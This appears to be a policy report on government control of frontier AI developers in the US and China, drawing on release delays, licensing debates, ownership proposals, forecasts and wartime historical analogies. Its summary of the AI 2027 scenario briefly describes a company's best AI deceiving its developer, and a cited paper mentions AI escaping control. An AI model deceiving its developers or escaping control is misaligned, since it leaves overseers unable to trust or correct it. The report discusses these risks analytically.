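OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The US government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners instead. OpenAI agreed and told officials which partners were taking part. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence firm RANE, reports that OpenAI called this the best way to reach a wider release but did not want the process to become the long-term default. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the announcement with the words "Bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

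The government got this delay with a request rather than a formal order, two weeks after it had shown what it could do to a company that resisted. OpenAI may have agreed out of fear, but it may also have thought the security concerns were reasonable or wanted good relations with a large customer.

### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, thinks the US government now has a "de facto" licensing system for frontier models. He makes the argument in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), a piece for the legal publication Lawfare, and at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to licensing, he argues, but together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. The export controls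 on Anthropic act as a threat to any developer that declines to take part.

Critics on the right had said much the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the supposedly voluntary testing program was really mandatory preapproval, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission and is penalized for going ahead without it. No American rule requires permission to release a frontier model, so the administration's denial is legally correct. But the government has shown that it can impose a heavy penalty, and a developer that expects one will ask first. The evidence for a settled system is still thin, since it comes from two releases within one month that the government handled differently. Axios' *AI+ Government* may describe the situation better as "shadow AI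 policy", meaning case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

The Trump administration reportedly completed its framework for early access in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release any. Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to each developer, which makes it harder to tell whether the system will favor one of them.

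Conner wants Congress to replace this arrangement with a law. Under it, the president could temporarily restrict a dangerous model but would have to disclose the decision, which courts could review and Congress might also be able to override. He regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this.

On October 4 President Trump also announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The task force can coordinate agencies but cannot give them powers that Congress has withheld. Clayton's appointment suggests that the White House sees frontier AI largely as a matter of national security.

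### Proposals for public ownership

The US government already owns part of Intel, a chipmaker in the AI supply chain. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had promised but not yet paid. The public shares in Intel's gains and losses, but the government has little formal say over the company's decisions because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

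Three proposals would extend public ownership to AI developers. Trump has shown interest in having the government take equity stakes in them. OpenAI has reportedly suggested a 5% public stake. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50% tax that companies would pay in stock.

| Proposal | Size of stake | How the public would get it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's interest in equity stakes | Not fixed | Probably by negotiation with each company, as with Intel | An expression of interest |
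| OpenAI's reported idea | 5% | With the company's consent | An idea without an agreement |
| Sanders's stock tax | 50% | By compulsion, under a new law | A proposal that Congress has not enacted |

Sanders's plan is the only one of the three large enough to change who owns the industry. It proposes a public fund worth $7 trillion that pays out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, so the plan's arithmetic is right.

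The $7 trillion figure is much less certain than the multiplication. For half of the companies' stock to be worth that much, the companies must be worth $14 trillion in total, even after investors have lost half of their holdings and started to worry about a second tax. A company that paid in new shares would also have to double its share count to give the public half. If it issued only half as many new shares as it already had, the public would own a third.

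The fund would then need $350 billion in cash every year. That is more than three times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August ($105 billion), and fast-growing companies seldom pay dividends. Larger and more profitable companies could contribute some of the money, but the fund might have to sell shares for the rest. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, the public's share would fall from 50% to about 30% in a decade (50% × 0.95¹⁰). Unless dividends covered the payments, making them would therefore reduce the public's influence over the companies.

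Government ownership also gives regulators a reason to be lenient with the company. Suppose the government owns 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and government experts find a flaw that would justify holding back a new model. If the delay would reduce the company's value by a tenth, the government's stake would lose $5 billion in value, or $50 billion if it owned half the company. That loss might influence the people who set the testers' budgets, even if the testers never think about it.

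The US government already has a financial interest in AI companies because it taxes their profits at 21%, but that tax applies to all of them. A stake in one developer would give the government a reason to approve that company's models faster than its rivals'. Conner raises the related possibility of a president blocking one company's release while approving that of a competitor in which he or his family had invested.

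Equal stakes in all developers would remove most of the reason to favor one, but officials would still profit when the whole industry avoided costly safety rules. Non-voting shares would not solve this, since the conflict comes from the money. Under OpenAI's idea, a 5% stake would probably give the government too few votes to control the company. It would also make the government a little more reluctant to use the powers it already has, which a developer might reasonably think is worth 5% of its stock.

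### How China steers its developers

The "state steering" that *The Cairo Review* describes in China is less improvised than the US approach, and Beijing began building it before the United States changed course.

Registration is the Chinese government's most formal instrument. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. Many of the forbidden topics are political.

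The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes China's registration process as a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. The institute was warning Washington against vetting models before release, so it had a reason to stress the parallel. Its description is fair for public services, but the registration rules do not cover a model that a company trains and keeps for its own research. The rules also do not keep the market small. By March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 generative AI services, many of them specialized products far from the frontier.

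The Chinese state is also a large customer. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, local governments across China quickly began using its models. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027. Public bodies and state-owned companies can create much of that demand, and developers that want their business have to meet their requirements. State buyers can support several suppliers at once, as the Pentagon did in 2025.

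Control of compute lets officials influence how models are developed as well as their release. Chips are scarce in China, partly because of American export controls, so help in getting them is valuable. Some cities give start-ups vouchers that cover part of their computing bills. National regulators have also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that regulators had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

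This pressure can backfire. The *Financial Times* had reported a month earlier that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but that persistent technical problems delayed the launch and forced the company to go back to Nvidia's chips for training. Officials could influence which hardware a private company tried without having the expertise to make it work. We can't tell from one delayed model how common such failures are.

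The Communist Party provides a less formal channel of influence. Chinese company law requires firms to let party members organize inside them, and executives have good reasons to listen to senior officials. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with leading private entrepreneurs. Outsiders can't see the conversations that follow such meetings, so it is hard to measure how much the party changes a developer's decisions.

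Chinese authorities own shares in some developers. In early 2025, funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu. But Zhipu also had private investors, and it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Local governments also compete to attract successful companies, which makes it harder to merge those companies into one national project.

### More control over as many developers

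State control over frontier AI has clearly risen in the United States. In early 2025 the federal government could test models if developers agreed, and buy them on terms both sides accepted. By July 2026 it had forced one developer to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to delay a launch. This power over release is the third step on the scale from reporting duties to full ownership, though the government has used it irregularly and on uncertain legal ground. It has threatened to direct a developer's work under the Defense Production Act but has not done so, and none of the ownership proposals has taken effect.

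These measures have not reduced the number of American frontier developers. Conner still counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clear leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies developing frontier models behind them. No government action merged any of these companies or forced one to close, and Anthropic kept growing even though it was the target of the two harshest measures.

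The Pentagon's leverage over Anthropic depended on having other developers to turn to, and a government with that leverage has less need to merge the companies. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

Its power over releases could still reduce competition if it repeatedly delayed the same company's models. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about a sixth of the four months by which the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in the first half of 2026. One delay of that length does little lasting damage, but several in a row could reduce a leading developer's customers and revenue, and therefore the compute available for its next model. No such pattern has appeared so far, and GPT-5.6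 was delayed too.

In China, government control was already high in 2023, because companies needed official approval to offer AI services to the public. It has since increased, mainly through pressure over chips and through local governments' investments. The number of serious developers has not fallen there either. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and Alibaba all train capable models and compete for the same customers, and Beijing has not combined them, even though a chip shortage gives it a reason to.

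## Scenarios, forecasts and opinion polls

The two best-known predictions of a national AI project, from 2024 and 2025, both gave dates. By December 2026 they had been more accurate about growing state control than about developers merging.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He set out the argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. It has five main steps:

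1. AI improves in sudden leaps. By 2025 or 2026 it outdoes people with PhDs at solving problems, and by 2027 or 2028 AI agents start to automate software engineering widely.
2. Leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close, much as physicists came to agree that an atomic bomb was possible.
3. Something frightens Washington. AI might help a novice make a bioweapon or hack critical systems on its own, or officials might discover Chinese spies inside the leading developers.
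4. Around 2026 or 2027 officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
5. The leading developers merge, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner thought this could happen without nationalization. He expected developers, cloud companies and the government to form something like a joint venture, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would agree to merge "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" into a privately owned consortium doing work directed by the government.

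He called his main claim descriptive, but much of the chapter argues that the project is necessary. He wrote that only a government could protect the weights from Chinese spies, and that no "random CEO" should command superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. As evidence that Washington would act suddenly, he cited two historical cases. Congress spent more than a tenth of GDP within weeks of taking Covid seriously, and the atomic bomb project began in earnest in December 1941 after two years of official dithering. These cases show that the government can move fast, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because he chose two emergencies in which it did.

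*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 21, 2026. Most of his forecasts about technology had held up. He expected AI to master a difficult science test called GPQA Diamond within a generation or two of models, and the best score rose from 60% to 94%. His political forecasts had held up much less well. Developers had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The US government had also loosened export controls, which he had expected it to tighten. A November 2025 order, the Genesis Mission, used language from the Manhattan Project but assigned national laboratories to AI-assisted science.

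The frightening demonstration arguably came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Officials responded by seeking early access to models and, in June, forcing one developer to withdraw two of them, but they did not start a government project. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so he could still be right, but this is evidence against the idea that a scare would lead to a merger.

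His success in forecasting technology should not make readers much more confident in the political half of the forecast. He extended computing trends that had already continued for years, whereas a merger depends on decisions by a few politicians and executives. He also runs an investment fund that stands to gain if markets come to share his view of AI progress.

### The merger in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Its Chinese competitor is DeepCent. The scenario draws on trend data, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

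| Scenario date | Event in the scenario | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalize AI research and pool it around DeepCent | Several Chinese developers still compete |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain | The Pentagon signed with four developers in 2025 and broke with one in 2026 |
| February 2027 | The president considers nationalization but settles for tighter security terms | Not yet due |
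| October 2027 | Officials join company leaders on a committee that oversees OpenBrain | Not yet due |
| November 2027, in one ending | The president folds the five closest American rivals into OpenBrain | Not yet due |

The scenario placed events in China too early and those in the United States too late. Its American officials still rely on contract terms in early 2027, but real officials had forced a model off the market by June 2026. The real conflict was also much more public than the one in the scenario.

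In the November merger, OpenBrain has found that its best AI was deceiving it and has gone back to a weaker but more transparent one, losing most of its lead over China. To restore the lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rivals' AGI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has 70%, but the rest of that is too scattered or too hard to secure.

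*AI 2027* explains in a footnote that the merger faces no legal challenge because the rivals' leaders agree not to sue and accept token payments for their chips. In return, they and many of their staff join the merged project, which answers to five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Without the leaders' consent, the order would face the disputes over seizure, trade secrets and compensation that make a compulsory merger very doubtful under current law.

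The merger happens in only one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. In the other, OpenBrain keeps racing, and the government spreads its AI throughout the military without combining the developers. *AI 2027* treats the racing ending, which was written first, as the more plausible continuation. It presents the merger ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, and stresses that this is not a recommendation. The scenario is therefore weaker evidence for a coming merger than its reputation might suggest, although officials draw up plans for one before the two endings split.

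A real president would also have trouble deciding which company should absorb the others. OpenBrain is clearly ahead in the scenario, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were close in both revenue and compute.

The authors added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from the authors' research group, AI Futures Project, moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as fully automated when a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In the scenario, the merger comes eight months after AI masters coding, so the same interval from mid-2028 would put it in early 2029.

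The group's next large scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a recommendation. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### Gradual control and four triggers

The June 2026 article in The Cairo Review predicts a slower path. Federal control grows from visibility to conditional permission and then to close operational ties, and a takeover becomes a serious option only if these fail to satisfy the government or a crisis intervenes. The author names four triggers that could speed this up:

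- A capability threshold. A model becomes plainly dangerous in hacking, biology, independent research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer thinks a general release would be unsafe.
- Loss of visibility. Officials learn too late about a major training run or release, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- Military dependence. The armed forces rely on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting, logistics or warning of attack, and the state demands guaranteed access and the power to override the developer.
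- A geopolitical shock. China makes a breakthrough, a large loophole in compute controls appears offshore, or a rival combines frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American advantage.

The author regards Mythos as an early version of the capability trigger. The article also cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which may mean that military dependence is growing. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the author reads as contingency planning.

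This account fits the record better than Aschenbrenner's, but it was written after the Pentagon dispute, the June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5, so it only had to explain those events, not predict them. Its stages are also so broad that almost any new rule counts as progress along the path. A sudden takeover would clearly contradict the prediction, as would a government giving up powers it had gained.

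But the article points out that each time Washington restricts an American model, customers have more reason to use open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, that Washington cannot switch off. Heavier control at home could therefore leave the controlled developers with more competition abroad.

### Why detailed scenarios persuade

Adding a detail to a story often makes it more convincing, even though it can only make the story less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though a break in relations is at least as likely as a break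 and an invasion together. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. The paper lists seven things the project must do: keep its lead over other countries, keep advanced AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome possible limits in hardware or software, avoid building AI that escapes control, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own leaders from grabbing power. If each step had an 80% chance of success given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would have a 21% chance (0.8⁷). At 90% each, it would have a 48% chance.

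Barnett and Scher give no such probabilities. They judge the project's risks of war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule to be high, and its risk of misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors to be low. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. They also doubt that light regulation can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance.

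An outcome can be more likely than any one detailed scenario that leads to it, because the probabilities of the different routes add up. For example, a government could end up with a single project after a theft, a war, a bankruptcy or an accident. GO-Science, the British government's science office, assigns no probabilities to the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026). It built them from different combinations of six uncertainties so that officials could test policies against them, and it expects the real future to mix elements of each.

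Predictions can also influence what they predict. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's essay was "performative" because treating AI as a contest for national survival made the dangerous world he described more likely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" five months after the essay appeared. The timing suggests a link but does not show that Aschenbrenner changed the commissioners' minds.

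### What forecasters expect

The most careful estimate comes from a workshop reported in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Participants studied who had built earlier inventions such as the computer and the atomic bomb, then used a structured procedure for collecting expert estimates. They estimated how likely a US government-led project was to build the first system to reach AIR-10, an advanced level of AI capability, assuming that the first such system is built in the United States by 2035.

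The average answer was 34%. A government-led consortium accounted for 14 percentage points of this, a single private contractor for 9, a government laboratory for 4, a nationalized company for 4, and a company under legal compulsion for 3. Specialists in the subject gave 40% and professional forecasters 28%. The participants were far from certain, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. Their estimate concerns who gets there first, and a consortium could win by a month and still have several strong rivals.

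Questions on forecasting websites address government control more directly. Metaculus pools its users' estimates on questions such as *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) and the older *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, which is about whether a state-owned body will develop AGI first. Kalshi is a real-money betting market whose terms are reproduced by PredictMarketCap and whose prices are tracked by Octagon AI. Manifold, which uses play money, has questions including *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* and *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*. The second tests Aschenbrenner's prediction, and a "yes" outcome requires, among other things, that at least 200 researchers move to a secure location.

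| Question | Probability | Date | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus) | 20% | November 2025 | 82 forecasters |
| Washington takes "operational control" of at least one privately owned AI company or project by the end of 2029 (Kalshi) | 40% | June 2026 | 419 contracts traded |
| US government "assumes ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory before January 1, 2029 (Manifold) | 23% | September 2025 | 9 traders |
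| US government runs a "Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029 (Manifold) | 35% | January 2025 | 42 traders |
| The group that develops the first AGI belongs to a nationalized organization (Metaculus) | 12% | December 2024 | 69 forecasters |

Kalshi's later deadline explains little of the gap between its 40% and Metaculus's 20%. A 20% chance over the three years to the end of 2028 is about 7% a year, which would give about 22% over the three and a half years left on the Kalshi contract. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in February 2026 may have raised expectations, though the Kalshi price had already reached 37% by March. So few people trade the contract that its price deserves little weight. In April it fell nine points and regained them two days later for no known reason.

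The wording of a question matters at least as much. The Kalshi contract would pay out even if the government took over only an obscure start-up and no frontier developer. A question about "soft nationalization" could resolve positively without any takeover. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) showed a 75% chance of soft nationalization for at least one frontier company, but only three people had answered. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* defines soft and hard nationalization separately, and counts any hard case as a soft one too.

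None of these forecasts gives the probability of one dominant developer under government control. The 14% for a government-led consortium comes closest, but it doesn't cover the size of the lead or what happens to rivals. In November 2025, Metaculus users put the chance that a single AI company will dominate the world economy five years after AGI at 6% (listed beside a related question by the user will_aldred, 2024). This can't simply be multiplied by Kalshi's 40%, because a government has more reason to take control of a company that has no equal, and because the two questions cover different periods.

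### Public opinion

In *AI 2027*, public anger helps drive the government to act. By July 2027 in the story, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve (both figures are invented). In October, a leaked memo about the company's AI sets off a much larger backlash.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. The question did not mention government ownership of AI companies, which people who want stricter rules may not support. Some might oppose it because they want strict regulation, since the government would have a conflict of interest in regulating companies it owned. To measure support for ownership, pollsters would have to ask separately about a small government stake, a majority stake and a government-run laboratory.

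## Historical cases of government takeover and state-built industry

A single historical case proves little about a national AI project, because both sides can cite one. People who predict or want such a project usually cite the Manhattan Project. Opponents can cite the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal attempt to replace imported oil that ended in 1986 after oil prices fell.

### How to use an analogy

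A fairer test is to choose cases before knowing which side they support and ask the same questions of each. Streb points out in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change* that one cannot tell from a single case what would have happened under a different policy, so he prefers to compare cases that are alike in most respects but differ in the policy being studied.

Three American cases show different relationships between the state and private companies. In the Manhattan Project, the government created a new industry. In 1917, it took over the railroads, which were already large private businesses. In the 1940s, it paid for a synthetic rubber industry that private companies planned and ran. The questions for each case are why the state acted, who owned the assets, who made the technical decisions, how fast the work went, what checks existed and how the arrangement ended. All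 three date from the world wars, so they are better evidence of what a government can do in an emergency than of what it would do in peacetime.

### The Manhattan Project and the atomic monopoly

The US government built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. President Roosevelt tentatively approved the work in January 1942, and the Army tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945.

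The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its most expensive year, it accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and hired more than 600,000 over its life, because many workers soon left.

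More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went into building and running the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. The government owned these plants, but contractors operated them. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, made the main decisions on the advice of scientists. He funded several methods of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work.

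The Manhattan Project had few outside checks. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to fund the project while knowing almost nothing about it. Secrecy also hid how far costs had risen. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* recounts that Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science organizer, had guessed the project would cost $400 million, a fifth of the final total. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

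The Manhattan Project's secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, passed bomb designs to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design and ended a four-year American monopoly on the weapon. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two.

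The government's monopoly at home lasted longer, until Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954. Even then they were slow to invest. The government paid most of the cost of the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened in 1957, and Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents the same year. The Atomic Energy Commission had taken over from the Army in January 1947. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress divided its work between two agencies in 1974. A government AI project might have a similar conflict of interest if one agency both built the models and judged their safety.

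### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

When the United States entered the First World War, freight jammed the railroads. The companies first tried to coordinate voluntarily through a Railroads' War Board, but EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime* describes the board as unable to manage so many separate lines. The companies also wanted to raise their rates to pay for new equipment. 1914-1918-online's *McAdoo, William Gibbs* explains that the government refused, and that the unions then threatened to strike because the companies could not afford the unions' pay demands.

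President Wilson announced the takeover of the railroads on December 26, 1917, and the government took control two days later. A 1916 law gave Wilson the statutory authority that Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952. About two million workers came under federal direction.

The government nationalized the railroads in the sense that it took full operational control, but the companies kept their property. Burns's *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* describes the government as renting the railroads. The government also suspended the antitrust laws that had stopped the railroads from pooling traffic. Under a law of March 1918, owners received their average operating income for the three years before the takeover, according to Claussen's *Railroad Administration, U.S.*

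Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the system, while experienced railroad managers handled most daily operations. The Railroad Administration cut duplicate passenger services and ordered 1,930 locomotives and more than 100,000 cars for $380 million, built to standard designs that any line could use. In 1918 McAdoo raised freight rates by about a quarter. The government had refused the private companies a similar increase a few months earlier, so the results of federal control do not show how well the companies would have done with the same freedom to raise rates.

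Congress provided the main check by setting an end date. The 1918 law required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. The Senate then rejected the Treaty of Versailles, so Congress needed another law to complete the return. Unions wanted federal control to continue, but neither Wilson nor the general public did, according to doc.surf's *United States Railroad Administration*. The companies got their railroads back on March 1, 1920, with a six-month profit guarantee. Settling the accounts took much longer, and the Railroad Administration formally closed only in 1939, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

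The railroad takeover was fast and reversible, which makes it an encouraging precedent for temporary federal control of AI developers. Joint operation of AI developers would be harder to reverse, though, because they would share knowledge as well as physical assets. The railroads still owned the same track after two years of joint operation. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pooled their research for that long, each would learn the others' trade secrets, and the government could not undo that by returning their data centers.

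### The synthetic rubber program

Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from 97% of its supply of natural rubber, which it needed for tires. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field 2025) shows that the government had plenty of warning. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had acquired American rights to German synthetic rubber patents, began proposing a domestic industry in 1939. Jesse Jones, who controlled the federal lending agencies, thought the plants would be a waste of money and canceled the program in February 1941. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building the plants that would make butadiene, the main ingredient of synthetic rubber.

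The government then paid for and owned 51 plants, which private companies ran in return for their costs plus a fixed fee. Field estimates that construction cost $700 million and two years of operation another $1.46 billion, together about as much as the Manhattan Project. The journal American Affairs puts the rubber program at a third of the Manhattan Project's cost, which matches the construction cost alone. Field also calculates that buying and storing enough natural rubber before the war would have cost $780 million and made the wartime synthetic output unnecessary.

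The government's Rubber Reserve Company signed patent agreements with oil, chemical and tire companies to share the technology. Some agreements let Rubber Reserve use a company's patents for free during the war. It paid an eighth of a cent per pound of butadiene and let the companies divide the money among themselves. Companies exchanged unpatented know-how through committees or a technical adviser.

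Solo (1959), in *Synthetic Rubber*, a critical study for a Senate subcommittee, found that this system of sharing data worked well enough for a few large companies but badly for newcomers. A company could request specific data only if it already knew that a rival had them. All requests went through one part-time adviser to the agency, who also arbitrated patent disputes and directed a research institute.

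The companies effectively made the technical decisions because the government had too little expertise to challenge them. Jones told investigators in 1942 that he knew nothing about the technical side and had thought "all you could do with alcohol was to drink it". Alcohol was one of the two main sources of butadiene. The oil companies had designed the program around the other, petroleum, which was cheaper in the long run but required more complex plants and competed with aviation fuel production.

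Congress changed this, partly because farm-state senators wanted a market for surplus grain. Their pressure led officials to approve more alcohol plants, which produced three-quarters of all butadiene up to June 1944. Congress also voted to create an independent rubber agency. Roosevelt vetoed the bill but appointed a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch. The committee found that no government agency had a clearly recognized group of independent experts to make the technical decisions.

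Streb gives the annual output of GR-S, the main synthetic rubber:

| Year | GR-S output (metric tons) | Output as a share of US rubber consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 231 | 0.0% |
| 1942 | 3,781 | 0.6% |
| 1943 | 185,175 | 23.4% |
| 1944 | 680,992 | 69.7% |
| 1945 | 730,914 | 69.2% |

This growth was very fast but came late. Baruch's committee had called for 596,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all types in 1943, which it expected to be the decisive year of the war. The plants made 217,235. Wilson (1945), in *Report of the Director of Rubber Programs to the War Production Board*, stated that no military operation had to wait for rubber. Field doubts this because he calculates that invading France in 1943, a year earlier than the real invasion, would have left the country more than 80,000 tons short. His figure is rough because it assumes the invasion would have needed all the extra rubber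 the country consumed in 1944. The Allies were also short of landing craft.

The program was worse at invention than at production. Streb compares it with the German chemical company I.G. Farben, which made the same rubber but sold it at fixed prices, so it kept any savings. Its unit costs at one plant fell by 36% between 1939 and early 1944. American unit costs would have stayed almost flat if the plants had used cheap petroleum butadiene from the start. German industry used forced labor, so its costs are a doubtful measure of how well its incentives worked. Streb's evidence on research is stronger. After the war, American investigators found better methods in German laboratories, including a way to make rubber at low temperatures, and American companies quickly brought them to market. The companies clearly had the skill to develop such methods themselves, and Streb thinks they had held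 back their best ideas because they would have had to share them.

Morris, in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, also judges the cooperative research a failure overall and concludes that government programs are better at improving existing products than at creating new ones.

The government sold most of the remaining plants in 1955. All but one of the plants that made finished GR-S received only one bid, from the company or companies already running them. Solo partly blames the patent agreements, which let operators build their own patented processes into public plants, so an outside buyer could not tell how much it would owe them in royalties. He preferred the Canadian approach, in which a state-owned company hired its own staff and competed in the market. A government AI consortium could also struggle to attract outside bidders when it broke up, because the companies that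 had operated it would know how to use its models and data centers better than any other buyer.

### How the cases compare with AI

Five features affect how well each case applies to frontier AI.

| Feature | Manhattan Project | Railroads | Synthetic rubber | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing private leaders | None | Many large companies | Companies with patents but little production | Several, with products on sale |
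| Mobile staff | Scientists joined for the war and many left after it | Most worked on local lines | Most stayed with their employers | Rivals compete for a small group of researchers |
| Commercial demand | None for bombs | Heavy | Weak while natural rubber was cheap, strong after the war | Very strong |
| Ease of copying | Designs were easy to steal, plants hard to build | Hard | Methods were easy to share, plants slow to build | Weights are easy to copy, computing capacity hard to build |
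| Clarity of the goal | Very clear | Clear | Clear | Disputed |

The railroads are the closest match to frontier AI in private leadership and commercial demand. Taking over AI developers, like taking over the railroads, would interrupt successful businesses with millions of customers. But railroad technology was mature, and the government mainly needed to coordinate the railroads' operations. A government that took over AI developers would also have to keep developing new technology.

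Synthetic rubber is the best match for a government-run consortium, because private companies held the knowledge and the state provided money and a common purpose. The rubber companies kept their own employees and worked under contract, so the government did not have to recruit staff. A similar arrangement for AI might also avoid the problem of researchers resigning. However, officials depended on the rubber companies for technical advice, and an AI project run this way would probably have the same weakness unless the government first hired its own experts.

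### Why the Manhattan Project may be a good model

The Manhattan Project built on the discovery of nuclear fission, which physicists had publicly announced in 1939, and most of the later expense was industrial. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argue that a similar effort could greatly speed up AGI once researchers understand the problem well enough to map a route. In 2020 this was a distant prospect. Developers can now reliably improve their models by adding compute, so a government could expect extra money to achieve more than it would have then.

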